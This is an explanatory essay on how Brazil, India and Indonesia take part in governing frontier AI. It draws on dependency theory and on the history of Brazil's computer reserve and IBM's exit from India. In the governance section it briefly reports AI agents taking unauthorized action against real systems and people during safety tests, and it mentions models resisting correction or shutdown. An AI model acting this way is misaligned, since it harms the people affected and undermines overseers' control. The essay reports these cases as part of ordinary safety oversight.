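# Middle-Income Countries in the Governance of Frontier AI: Brazil, India, Indonesia and Technology Dependence

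## Which countries are meant, and where do they stand in frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China, and people in almost every country use them. Middle-income countries such as Brazil, India and Indonesia account for a large share of that use, but none of these three has a company that trains frontier models. Their governments take part in governing the technology by writing rules, funding local models and sending delegations to international meetings on AI safety, but it is much less clear how far these efforts influence the frontier models themselves.

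### The country groups

"Middle-income" is a World Bank category. Every July the Bank, an international lender to developing countries, sorts economies by their gross national income (GNI) per person in the previous year. According to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), the lower-middle band now runs from $1,176 to $4,635 a year and the upper-middle band from $4,636 to $14,375. In the World Bank's country list for the previous year, India, Kenya and Nigeria were in the lower of these bands and Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa were in the upper, and none of the seven has moved since. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) lists the six countries that changed band in July 2026. The only ones that matter much for AI are Viet Nam and the Philippines, which rose to upper-middle income, joining Indonesia and Malaysia, as Fortune (2026) noted.

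A country can change income band without much else changing. Jordan moved up in the same round largely because its statisticians revised the national accounts, raising the estimated size of its economy by nearly 10%.

China is still a middle-income country, but its GNI per person is $14,230, only $145 below the high-income line, according to Human Progress, a website that collects development data. It is in the same income group as Brazil, but its position in AI is closer to that of the United States, because Chinese companies train some of the world's strongest models and the Chinese government can regulate those companies directly. Any study of how countries fare without a frontier developer therefore has to treat China separately.

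Writers on AI also use three other labels that overlap with this one. "Global South" is a political term for Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, most of Asia and the Pacific islands. It has no official membership, and many people also apply it to rich states such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an "AI middle power" as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models. Earlier writers reserved the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped that condition because it would have excluded Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for companies that supply AI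 models. The term describes a jurisdiction's position in the AI economy and doesn't indicate its wealth, since the sample also includes the European Union.

"Global Majority" refers mainly to people of African, Asian, Latin American and Indigenous descent, who make up most of humanity, rather than to states. Writers who choose the term are usually making a point about representation. Schwab and colleagues cite Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji, who argue that international AI governance neglects Global Majority priorities.

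These labels don't always apply to the same countries. Canada is an AI middle power but neither middle-income nor Southern. Togo, which entered the lower-middle-income band in July 2026, is both middle-income and Southern but has little influence on AI as a market or a rule-maker. Brazil, India and Indonesia fit every label, which is one reason they make good test cases.

### The vocabulary of frontier AI

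General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build products on them. The legal definition in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires, among other things, that a model be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however its maker sells it. The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT chatbot meet this definition, but a program that only reads X-rays does not.

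Frontier models are the most capable AI models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers use the amount of computing as a stand-in. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, counts a model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold, and 20,000 such chips running without a pause would need about two months. This computing power, known as "compute", comes mostly from specialised chips (GPUs) in data centers.

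Schwab and colleagues use California's computing threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Outside estimates as of 30 July 2026 put France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere below it, although both train general-purpose models. The threshold is convenient but rough. Models trained with the same amount of computing can differ a good deal in ability, and more developers will pass a fixed threshold each year as chips improve.

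Training sets a model's weights, which are billions or even trillions of numerical parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and customers reach those models over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights other people can download, run and modify. The difference matters a great deal to a country without a frontier developer, because a company can withdraw or alter a model it hosts but not a copy that someone has already downloaded.

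AI safety governance is the body of rules, tests and agreements by which governments and companies try to keep such models from causing serious harm. Schwab and colleagues divide it into four areas:

- **Risk assessment:** before release, a developer works out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or whether the model might resist correction or shutdown.
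- **Testing:** the developer, or preferably somebody independent of it, runs the model to see what it can and will do.
- **Prohibitions:** a government bans certain uses or abilities outright (people often call these "red lines") and watches for breaches.
- **Incident reporting:** companies must tell an authority when something has gone seriously wrong.

Testing AI models can itself cause incidents. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed nineteen events across ten test runs in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real systems and people.

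A rule in any of these areas can apply to the model itself or to the products that companies build on it. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer settles before releasing the model. A regulator in Brasília or Jakarta can act against a local app that spreads the images, but it has far less influence over the developer's decisions because, as Schwab and colleagues put it, such a state governs models from "companies it cannot license or tax".

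### Who builds the models and who uses them

High-income countries have 17% of the world's people but account for 87% of notable AI models and 91% of venture capital funding for AI, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*. Data center capacity is similarly concentrated. The remaining 13% of models includes China's, because the Bank classes China as middle-income, so the share from countries like Brazil and India is smaller than that figure suggests.

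Use is spread much more widely. The same World Bank report found that in mid-2025 more than 40% of ChatGPT's global traffic came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so this traffic came overwhelmingly from countries without a frontier developer. But middle-income countries other than China have over half of the world's population, so their people use ChatGPT less per head than people in rich countries do.

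Prabhjeet Singh, the head of OpenAI's Indian business, said in an interview that India now has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). OpenAI had counted more than 100 million weekly users there in February 2026. Singh said the number had doubled since January but gave no total. ChatGPT has more than a billion users worldwide, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Hindi is not among those three even though India has the most users, which suggests that many Indians use the chatbot in English.

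Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) offers the best comparison across countries of the use of all generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), not just ChatGPT. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. The world figure was 17.8%. Viet Nam reached 26.5%, South Africa 23.1%, Malaysia 21.8%, Brazil 19.1%, India 17.6%, Indonesia 14.1% and Kenya 8.7%, compared with 31.3% in the United States. Because India has about a billion people of working age, its rate implies something like 175 million users, compared with about 70 million in the United States.

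These estimates deserve some caution. Microsoft starts from usage data on its own software and then adjusts for each country's mix of devices and internet access, and the adjustment matters more where most people go online by phone. Nigeria's rate of 10.1% is identical to those of eleven other West African countries, in this period and in both earlier ones, so it is evidently a regional estimate. Surveys can also give very different numbers. NeoFeed (2026), a Brazilian business news site, cites one from January 2026 in which 71% of Brazilian adults said they had used a chatbot at some point. Much of the gap between 71% and 19% must come from the question, since far more people will have ever tried a chatbot than used one in a given quarter. NeoFeed also reports that the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* found Brazilians use generative AI far more than their income, infrastructure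 or schooling would predict.

OpenAI and Microsoft, the two companies with the most data, disagree about whether poorer countries are catching up in AI adoption. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the gap was closing. Microsoft found it widening, from 9.8 percentage points between the Global North and Global South in the first half of 2025 to 12.1 points in early 2026. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's next update, gives second-quarter rates of 28.8% for the North and 16.2% for the South, a gap of 12.6 points.

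Microsoft's evidence on whether the Global South is catching up in AI use is stronger than OpenAI's. OpenAI ranks countries by messages per person, counting only individual ChatGPT accounts, and of the three countries it names as the biggest climbers, only Peru is middle-income, while Uruguay and Costa Rica are high-income. Microsoft's figures cover more products and show no catching up, even in relative terms. Between early 2025 and early 2026, use grew by about 20% in the North and 18% in the South. Part of the gap exists because fewer people in the South use the internet, about 66% against 90% in the North. Among internet users alone, the rates of AI use would be roughly 23% in the South and 31% in the North.

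### Brazil, India and Indonesia side by side

| | Brazil | India | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income band, from July 2026 | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | Upper-middle |
| Population, rounded | 213 million | 1.46 billion | 285 million |
| People aged 15–64 using generative AI, early 2026, as Microsoft estimates | 19.1% | 17.6% | 14.1% |
| The same, first half of 2025 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 11.7% |
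| Main AI institution | National Data Protection Agency (ANPD) | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi) |
| Main groupings | G20, BRICS, Mercosur | G20, BRICS, Quad | G20, BRICS, ASEAN |

Brazil, India and Indonesia all belong to the G20, the forum of large economies, and to BRICS, which began as a group of big emerging economies and which Indonesia joined in 2025. Brazil is also in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc; Indonesia is in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states; and India is in the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia. Their institutions also differ in kind. Brazil's ANPD is a regulator that came to AI through privacy law, the IndiaAI Mission is mainly a funding program, and Indonesia's Komdigi is a ministry with power over online platforms.

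The question is whether countries that use these systems heavily but build none of them can affect how the systems behave. A large number of users could give them influence, since no company wants to lose its largest market. But that influence depends on what the company would lose by leaving, and Singh described OpenAI's problem in India as turning active users into paying ones. A hundred million people on a free plan may therefore give a government less leverage than their number suggests.

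Analysts disagree about what middle-income countries should do. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues test, argues that AI middle powers cannot realistically constrain frontier developers through domestic law and would do better to govern how people deploy the models. He thinks their pursuit of AI sovereignty will leave them on a "permanent periphery". Schwab and colleagues reply that nobody can judge this without knowing what these states have enacted, and that governments can close some of the gaps in their own rules without waiting for an international agreement. According to NeoFeed, the World Bank advises middle-income countries to adapt AI to local needs and leave the race to build giant data centers to the United States and China. That may well be sound economics, but it leaves decisions about how a model behaves to the companies that train it.

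Leicht's word "periphery" dates back at least to the late 1940s, when economists in Latin America began using it for countries that exported raw materials and imported machines. They also had a theory of why such countries struggled to change this pattern of trade.

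## What does the theory of center and periphery say about technology?

The Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch set out the theory of center and periphery in 1949 for the United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America (ECLA, now ECLAC), which he then led until 1963. The development economist Albert Hirschman called his text "the Latin American manifesto", according to the commission's guide *Raúl Prebisch and the challenges of development of the XXI century*.

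The center consists of the economies that create and own leading technology, and the periphery of those that import it and sell simpler goods. Economists in this tradition call themselves structuralists because they attribute a country's poverty more to its place in the world economy than to its own slowness in modernizing. The dependency theorists, who followed in the 1960s, were mostly further to the left and cared more about who owned the factories and patents than about prices.

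### Who gains when productivity rises

*The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems* (Prebisch, 1950) used price records to dispute the view, held by trade economists of the time, that a country selling coffee had no need to make machines. These economists reasoned that as factories became more efficient, machines would get cheaper, and the coffee exporter would share in the progress by buying them. Prebisch reported that the quantity of food and raw materials that bought 100 units of manufactured goods in the late 1870s bought only 64 by 1936–38.

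A country's terms of trade are the prices of its exports divided by the prices of its imports. Suppose a country exports 100 sacks of coffee at $1 each and spends the money on 100 imported tools, also at $1 each. Its farmers then double their productivity, so the same labor yields 200 sacks, but the price of coffee halves to 50 cents. The 200 sacks earn $100, which still buys only 100 tools, so the farmers are no better off. The whole gain has gone to the foreign buyers, who get twice as much coffee for the same money. If the price had fallen only to 75 cents, the country could have bought 150 tools and kept part of the gain.

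In Prebisch's example, productivity rises 20% in farming and 60% in industry. If prices fell in line with costs, manufactured goods would become cheaper relative to crops, and farmers could buy 40% more of them. But if incomes in industry rose faster than productivity there, farmers could buy only 12% more, while industrial producers could buy 68% more.

Prebisch used wages to explain why commodity prices fall relative to industrial prices over time. In a boom, competition for workers and pressure from unions turn part of the profits at the center into higher pay. When the slump comes, those workers resist pay cuts, so the pressure to reduce costs shifts to the suppliers of raw materials, whose workers mostly had no unions. Commodity prices rise faster than industrial prices in the boom but fall further in the slump, and the gap widens over many cycles.

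Hans Singer, an economist at the UN, published a similar argument in *The Distribution of Gains between Investing and Borrowing Countries* in May 1950, the same month that the English version of Prebisch's text came out (Toye and Toye, 2003, *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis*). Economists have argued about the evidence ever since. P. T. Ellsworth objected in 1956 that changes in shipping costs could account for much of the measured decline, and Prebisch regretted that his price indexes ignored improvements in the quality of manufactures. According to the encyclopedia entry *Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis*, Charles Kindleberger found no conclusive decline for primary products as such but some decline for the countries that exported them.

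Looking back after three decades, Singer considered the thesis vindicated. Excluding oil and gold, the prices of thirty commodities had fallen by 32% relative to manufactures between 1957 and early 1982. But the size of the fall depends heavily on the dates. It is only 14% between the 1957–60 average and the 1978–81 average, and including oil reverses the result. Singer also conceded that falling terms of trade don't prove that a country is losing. In the coffee example, the country can still buy as much as before even though its terms of trade halve. He had questioned how the gains were divided.

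Using data by country, Hadass and Williamson (2001) found in *Terms of Trade Shocks and Economic Performance 1870-1940* that price shocks affected long-run growth differently in the center and the periphery. This supports the idea that a country's position matters for its growth, but does little to settle whether commodity prices must always fall.

Singer's work most relevant to AI dates from 1971, when he shifted his argument from types of goods to types of countries. His teacher Joseph Schumpeter held that whoever makes a new and sophisticated product earns something like a monopoly profit until others learn to make it. Singer applied this to nations. A country could move from exporting coffee to exporting textiles or radios and still trade on poor terms, because the newest products, and the research behind them, would come from other countries.

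### What comes with an imported machine

Prebisch thought technology was available to any country with the ability and patience to absorb it. He recommended industrialization, paid for partly by exports and foreign investment. Brazil, Argentina and Mexico industrialized, but by the late 1960s many of their economists had concluded that dependence had only changed form.

In *Dialectics of Dependency*, an essay first published in Spanish in the 1970s, Marini (2021) defines dependence as "a relationship of subordination between formally independent nations". In *The Structure of Dependence*, Dos Santos (1970) calls an economy dependent when it can expand only as a reflection of another's expansion, whether the effect on it is good or bad. He distinguished three forms of dependence. The colonial form was based on trade monopolies. In the second, which took shape in the late nineteenth century,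 foreign capital paid for mines and plantations. After the Second World War came what he called technological-industrial dependence, in which multinational companies build factories in poorer countries to sell to the people there.

Patents were central to this last form. A Brazilian manufacturer could not buy the best machinery outright, because the firms that owned it preferred to charge royalties or bring it in as their own investment. Often they sent machines they had already replaced at home. del Valle Rivera and Torres Hernández (2019), summarizing Dos Santos, add that foreign capital combines with the most dynamic local businesses and so controls the country's growth.

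Dos Santos calculated that between 1946 and 1967 about $2.70 left Latin America as profit for every new dollar that U.S. companies brought in for direct investment. This ratio is weaker evidence than it looks because the profits came from everything the companies had ever invested there, including reinvested profits, and because it leaves out the wages and taxes the factories paid and the goods they produced.

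Celso Furtado, a Brazilian economist who worked with Prebisch at ECLA and went into exile after the 1964 coup, looked at what people bought. Loureiro, Rugitsky and Saad-Filho (2021), in *Celso Furtado and the Myth of Economic Development*, describe a loop in his work from the 1960s and 1970s:

1. A rich minority copies the consumption of the center, with its cars and household appliances.
2. Local industry grows up to supply these goods, using methods that need much machinery and few workers.
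3. Most people therefore remain in poorly paid work, and income stays concentrated.
4. The rich minority remains the main market for industry, so investors go on making the same goods.

Furtado called the first step cultural dependence. He first predicted that the loop would end in stagnation, but Brazil's economy boomed between 1968 and 1973. He then argued that growth could continue, but only with rising inequality. Lance Taylor and Edmar Bacha built a mathematical model with that result in 1976. Alain de Janvry and Elisabeth Sadoulet later showed that a similar process could also reduce inequality, depending on the economy. Loureiro and colleagues treat the loop as a useful account of how supply and demand shape each other, and that account holds despite the failed prediction.

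A group of Argentine scientists examined technology itself more closely. One of them, the mathematician Oscar Varsavsky, argued in the 1970s that there is no single best technology, only "technological styles" that suit different kinds of society. He thought a country should decide what sort of society it wants and then choose or invent methods to match. Machines designed where wages are high save labor, for instance, which may be the wrong goal in a country with too few jobs. This mismatch can arise without anyone intending harm, because designers solve the problems around them and their machines are then used elsewhere.

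Amílcar Herrera, a geologist, asked why Latin American governments praised science but made little use of it. He distinguished a country's explicit science policy, set out in its laws and plans, from its implicit one, which is what its ruling groups actually want from science. If industry imports its methods, it has no use for local research, however well the state funds it.

Jorge Sábato, a metallurgist at Argentina's atomic energy commission, had a more practical idea. He observed that foreign suppliers sold technology as a closed package of design, equipment, construction and finance. He wanted buyers to open the package, learn what each part did, make what they could and shop around for the rest. When Argentina ordered its first nuclear power plant from the German company Siemens in 1968, the commission's own staff had done the feasibility study, and the commission pressed for Argentine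 firms to do part of the work. The plant was still a German design. Sábato expected buyers to know more at each new purchase, rather than to become independent all at once.

### Growth without control

Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a sociologist who later became president of Brazil, rejected the view that dependence makes growth impossible. In *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1972), he argued that dependency and development "are not contradictory terms". Manufacturing's share of U.S. direct investment in Brazil rose from 24% in 1929 to 69% in 1968. A mining company that exports everything has no interest in local incomes, but Volkswagen needed some Brazilians to prosper so that they could buy its cars.

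*Dependency and Development in Latin America* (Cardoso and Faletto, 1979; first published in Spanish in 1969) treats development as a social process in which the alliances between local classes and foreign interests differ from country to country. Real growth in partnership with foreign capital, and on its terms, is usually called associated-dependent development. Under this pattern, the machines that make other goods were still produced abroad. Cardoso thought technology mattered less as equipment than as a way for corporations to keep control.

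In *Dependent Development* (1979), the American sociologist Peter Evans described a triple alliance in Brazil. Multinationals brought technology, state companies brought finance and political backing, and large local firms brought knowledge of the country. All three gained, so each had reason to keep the arrangement going. Evans also found that the state could bargain for more production inside Brazil but had much less success in getting multinationals to move their research there.

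In the 1970s, the American sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein used the term "semi-periphery" for countries like Brazil that lie between center and periphery. These countries have some industry and bargaining power, and often dominate poorer neighbors, but still rely on the center. Wallerstein thought they stabilized the whole system because they have something to lose and hope to rise. Writers in this tradition usually place both Brazil and India in the semi-periphery. If Wallerstein was right, the two countries may bargain more readily for a better position for themselves than for a change in the rules.

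Hirschman had already shown, in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), how trade between unequal partners turns into political influence. His main case was Nazi Germany's trade with southeastern Europe. By 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for little more than 1% of Germany's. Both countries gained from the trade, but Germany could end it with little loss and Bulgaria could not. This difference gave Germany influence over Bulgaria even when it made no threats. Hirschman also noted that exporters who depended on the German market would press their own government to stay on good terms with Germany.

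For India's market power over OpenAI, this means setting what the company would lose by leaving against what Indians would lose if it left.

### Objections and replies

The most damaging objection to the theory is the rise of South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea was poorer than Brazil in 1960, and Taiwan was a poor agricultural exporter not long before that. Both are now high-income economies, and their companies make many of the chips that frontier AI runs on. Singer admitted that in 1950 he had found it hard to imagine poor countries exporting manufactures on such a scale.

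Defenders of the theory reply that neither place caught up by relying on the market. The South Korean government limited foreign ownership, favored loans and licenses over foreign-owned factories, and gave cheap credit to companies that met export targets. Both places also had American support as front-line states in the Cold War. This is a fair account, but it creates a problem for the theory. If the right policies can take a country out of the periphery, its position in the world economy cannot fully explain its poverty. The theory must also explain why other governments did not adopt those policies or could not make them work. China, which has frontier AI developers despite its middle income, raises the same difficulty.

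Bill Warren, a British Marxist, attacked dependency theory from the left in the 1970s. He argued that foreign capital had spread industry through poor countries, that their growth since 1945 had been fast by any historical standard, and that the main obstacles to further growth were internal. Cardoso would have accepted much of this, but he disagreed with Warren's expectation that growth would reduce foreign control.

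In 1975 the Oxford economist Sanjaya Lall pointed out that foreign companies owned a larger share of industry in Canada and Belgium than in India or Pakistan, yet nobody called Canada underdeveloped. So either dependence does not cause underdevelopment, or the word "dependence" is being used to mean something else. Much the same objection applies to AI, because Canada, like Brazil, has no frontier developer and relies on American models. If the two countries have equally little influence over those models, then the cause is the lack of a frontier developer, and being on the economic periphery adds nothing to the explanation. A comparison with rich AI middle powers is therefore necessary.

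Critics accuse dependency theorists of determinism, saying that they leave no room for choice and can explain any outcome after the event. *Dependency* (Palma, 1978) separates the writers who fit this charge from those who do not. Andre Gunder Frank's general theory held that capitalism can only underdevelop the periphery, and growth in Brazil or South Korea refutes it. Cardoso and Faletto offered a method for studying particular countries, in which local politics can change the result. Cardoso himself disliked the crude versions of dependency theory. In *The Consumption of Dependency Theory in the United States*, he imagined a visitor from space at a conference on Latin America who concludes that human brains can think only in pairs of opposites.

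Palma's distinction protects the better version of the theory from refutation, but it may leave that version with no definite claims to test. If the method can fit every case, it predicts nothing, so anyone who applies it to AI has to say beforehand which findings would count against it.

### From factories to AI models

Much recent writing extends these ideas to digital technology. *A Comprehensive and Critical Literature Review of Dependency Theory* (2025) draws on 183 sources to describe "digital dependency", in which poorer countries supply raw data and cheap online labor and receive software and platforms that they do not control. The way the review selected its sources somewhat weakens its conclusion that the theory remains indispensable. It covered only English-language works that already used dependency theory or a related framework, so people who had found the theory unhelpful were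 unlikely to appear.

Timcke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, applies the older idea of unequal exchange, which holds that low wages in the periphery transfer value to the center through ordinary trade. Kenyan workers label training data for $1 to $2 an hour, and factories in Viet Nam, Malaysia and the Philippines make some of the hardware, while American firms hold the intellectual property, the computing power and the access to customers. This division of work is real, but low wages are a doubtful explanation for who profits from it, because Timcke also finds that labor is a small part of the cost of AI compared with chips, energy and buildings. If so, paying data labelers more would barely change who profits.

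Timcke's argument about capital is better. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, and leading companies now spend more than most governments can afford. South Korea caught up in industries that a determined state could afford to enter, and Timcke doubts whether countries can do the same in AI, especially now that rich countries also restrict exports of advanced chips.

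Prebisch's price argument fits AI poorly. Hundreds of millions of people in middle-income countries use chatbots without paying, so the periphery does receive part of the benefit of progress at the center, much as the trade economists of his day would have predicted. The later arguments about control apply more easily. A user in Jakarta can gain a great deal from a model while having no say in what it refuses to do, whose account of history it gives, or whether it will be available next year. A chatbot subscription also resembles Sábato's closed package because it bundles the chips, the trained model, the rules for its behavior and the hosting, though an open-weight model opens part of that package.

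### Five predictions

None of the early writers had AI in mind, so the following predictions adapt their claims to it. The first four follow fairly closely from their work. The fifth is an extension, because structuralists wrote much more about machines than about regulation.

The first prediction, drawn from Singer and Cardoso, is that high-value activities stay at the center while the use of AI spreads. In AI, these activities are designing the chips, training the frontier models and owning the results. They are already concentrated at the center, so the test is how their distribution changes, and ownership matters more than location. A data center near São Paulo that belongs to an American company and runs American models would not count as a move away from the center. A frontier developer in a middle-income country other than China would be strong evidence against the prediction, as would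 a steady rise in the share of AI revenue that local companies keep.

**Prediction 2: Local capacity grows on the center's terms.** Cardoso and Evans would expect Brazil, India and Indonesia to acquire models, computing power and skilled engineers, mostly through partnerships that foreign companies design. A skeptic can always find a foreign component somewhere, so finding one shouldn't be enough to confirm the prediction. The prediction fails for a country if its domestic model can keep running and improving after a foreign supplier cuts off chips, cloud credits or licenses. It also fails if governments regularly get suppliers to accept conditions they dislike, such as the transfer of technical knowledge. Brazil and India tried to set such conditions for computers long before AI.

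**Prediction 3: Domestic groups that gain from dependence defend it.** Hirschman's exporters and Evans's local partners probably have successors in AI, such as start-ups that build on foreign models, companies that resell foreign cloud services, and ministries that want data center investment. These groups should oppose rules that might drive suppliers away. Opposition alone is weak evidence, because a business may resist a rule that is simply bad. Support for a foreign supplier over a workable local alternative would be stronger evidence. The prediction is wrong if these groups often campaign for binding duties on foreign developers despite some harm to themselves, or if governments routinely overrule them.

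**The fourth prediction is that imported systems carry their makers' priorities.** Varsavsky said this of machinery, and researchers can measure it in AI models because the models answer moral and political questions directly. If the prediction is right, a model's answers should be closer to opinion in its home country than to opinion in Brazil, India or Indonesia, even when people write to it in Portuguese, Hindi or Indonesian. Models that match Indian opinion as well as they match American opinion would count against the prediction. So would a finding that people in these countries want the same things from a model as its developers do, because then the developers would not be imposing their priorities. People in these countries may well agree with developers that a model should refuse to help build a biological weapon, but disagree with them about jokes on religion, so researchers have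 to test each topic separately.

**Prediction 5: The periphery adopts more rules than it writes.** Prebisch complained that the economics taught in rich countries had a "false sense of universality" and that Latin Americans had too often adopted it whole. The equivalent in AI governance would be laws that borrow categories from the European Union or the United States, and declarations that delegates from the South sign but did not draft. Borrowing can be sensible, since a small regulator saves effort by using definitions that companies already know. Evidence against the prediction would be a provision that lawmakers in Brasília, New Delhi or Jakarta wrote first and other countries copied, or one that led a frontier developer to change its model for everybody.

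## What happened when Brazil and India resisted technology dependence before AI?

Long before they had AI policies, Brazil and India tried to make foreign technology companies accept terms the companies disliked. Brazil closed part of its computer market and later overrode a drug company's patent. India told foreign companies to sell most of their Indian operations to Indians, and both countries joined a campaign at the United Nations for a worldwide code of conduct. Some of these attempts worked, so they are an early test of the second prediction, that local capacity grows on the center's terms.

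### Brazil's reserved computer market

In the early 1970s Brazil was the world's twelfth-largest computer market, and its computers came from foreign companies, mainly IBM. The navy was uneasy about relying on these companies for the electronics in its warships, and planners at the national development bank saw an opportunity in minicomputers, which cost less to develop than IBM's large machines. *The Power of Ideology* (Adler, 1987) follows the engineers and officials who turned these concerns into a policy. They were willing to buy foreign designs, provided that Brazilians learned enough from them to create the next ones themselves.

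Brazilian officials got their power over the computer industry from import controls. From December 1975, a government commission called CAPRE reviewed every contract for data-processing equipment that involved imports, and in 1976 it approved $115 million of the $250 million buyers requested. When IBM announced that year that it would build a minicomputer in Brazil, nearly 400 potential customers came forward. CAPRE responded by proposing to reserve the market for small computers for Brazilian firms. Sixteen companies, seven of them foreign, bid in 1977 for the right to make minicomputers, and CAPRE chose the state-backed company Cobra and three private Brazilian groups. Each private group could license a foreign design once, for at most 3% of sales, and had to develop the next model itself.

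Foreign suppliers were divided over such terms. Digital, the largest minicomputer maker, insisted on a majority share in Cobra. Data General, the second largest, refused to hand over its patents and blueprints when the licence ended. Cobra instead found two smaller companies that would share what they knew, Ferranti in Britain and Sycor in the United States. Data General asked the American government to stop other companies from making such deals, but the government did not intervene directly. In 1984 the Brazilian Congress passed the Informatics Law, which protected local firms for eight more years. *The Brazilian Microcomputer Industry*, an economics dissertation, notes that England, Germany, India, Japan and Korea also sheltered young computer industries, but that Brazil's policy was unusually broad and unusually hostile to foreign participation.

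Evans (1995) compares Brazil, India and South Korea in *Embedded Autonomy* to explain why some states are better than others at starting new industries. In Brazil, according to the chapter *The Rise of Local Firms* (1995), local firms' computing revenue rose from $190 million in 1979 to $4.2 billion in 1989, and their market share from 23% to 59%. The number of university graduates they employed rose from about 1,500 to 17,600 over that decade. Foreign companies' revenue also grew, from $640 million to $2.9 billion, because Brazil's market reserve left them the large machines. In 1990 IBM's Brazilian subsidiary still had five times the revenue of the biggest Brazilian computer maker.

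Buyers paid for this growth. Adler put the average price of a computer in Brazil at about two and a half times the international level, and William Cline argued in a 1987 study funded by IBM that the policy robbed consumers and held back other industries. Evans accepts that costs were high and quality lagged, but replies that foreign subsidiaries in Brazil marked up their machines at least as much as local makers did. This shows that local inefficiency was not the only cause of high prices, but it is a weaker defense of the policy than it seems, because import controls also protected the subsidiaries.

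The policy worked best in banking. Brazil's largest banks owned computer makers and were also their main customers, so the engineers knew exactly what the banks needed. By mid-1988, Brazilian systems for automating banks cost 30% less than comparable foreign ones, even though the hardware inside them cost more. The policy did much worse in software. Officials had favored hardware, and Brazil exported only about $100,000 in software in the last four years of the 1980s.

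### The American trade case and the end of the reserve

In September 1985, the Reagan administration opened a case against Brazil's computer policy under Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president retaliate against foreign trade practices that he finds unreasonable. Brazil answered with a note of regret, summarized in *United States Investigation of Brazilian Informatics Law and Practices* (1985), a document from GATT, the world trade agreement of the time. A year later, a confidential memo from the Office of the United States Trade Representative, *Brazilian Informatics Section 301* (1986), estimated that American companies were losing between $337 million and $452 million in sales a year. Washington threatened reprisals against Brazilian shoes and clothing, according to the trade bulletin SUNS (1986).

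The memo shows that American computer companies were wary of the case, because several had large investments in Brazil and feared counter-retaliation. The administration went ahead, mostly because it feared that other industries in Brazil, and other developing countries, would copy the reserve. Brazil offered copyright protection for software and said it did not intend to renew the reserve after 1992, but it offered almost nothing on foreign investment. In November 1987, President Reagan announced sanctions worth about $105 million. Brazil passed a software copyright law the next month, and the sanctions never took effect.

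American pressure therefore changed Brazil's copyright law, but the loss of support at home probably did more to end the reserve. Seward, a political scientist, describes how firms that did serious research lost ground to rivals that smuggled components or copied foreign designs. By 1987 Colonel Edison Dytz, an architect of the Informatics Law, was attacking the policy. President Fernando Collor, who took office in 1990, opened the industry to foreign partners, and the reserve expired in 1992. Digital soon owned 83% of the computer maker Elebra, and IBM raised its share of a joint venture with another Brazilian firm from 49% to 70%. Local hardware firms cut their research spending by a third between 1989 and 1990.

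Evans's conclusion is less gloomy than these figures. IBM and Digital wanted Brazilian partners because the reserve had created companies with engineers, customers and service networks. But once those companies had foreign partners, they needed the state less, so the policy's success weakened its political support. This partly supports the third prediction, that domestic groups which gain from dependence defend it. While the reserve lasted, though, computer makers and scientists campaigned for a binding restriction on foreign companies, which they won in 1984.

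### India and IBM

India's Foreign Exchange Regulation Act of 1973 generally limited foreigners to 40% of a company's shares. Of the 881 companies that applied to keep a larger foreign share, 150 got permission, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. Only 54 had applied to leave India by 1977–78, so most of the others probably complied.

Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the Parliament of India (1977) that IBM had written on 7 November to say it could not meet the ownership requirement and would close its operations. He told the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1977), that IBM had agreed to leave by the end of May 1978 and to hand its spare parts, tools and test equipment to the state-owned Computer Maintenance Corporation (CMC). Business Today, an Indian magazine, describes the ownership law as a convenient tool for a new electronics department that wanted to control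 the industry.

People often credit IBM's departure with creating India's software industry, which is partly true. Hindustan Computers (HCL), founded with about $20,000, launched its first computer in 1977. With IBM gone, some banks and businesses had to consider software that did not depend on IBM machines. By 1983–84, HCL was adapting the UNIX operating system for office use, before most rich countries thought it practical.

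But software exports began earlier and had other causes. Bassett, in *Foreign Computers in 1960s India*, traces them to the 1960s, when the government required buyers of foreign computers to guarantee that the machines would earn foreign currency. The Tata business group founded its consultancy in 1968 and built an export business under those rules. State pressure therefore helped create the industry, but through a different rule from the one that drove out IBM. Bassett's account is in tension with Mistree (2019), who argues that government control held the industry back from the 1960s to the 1980s.

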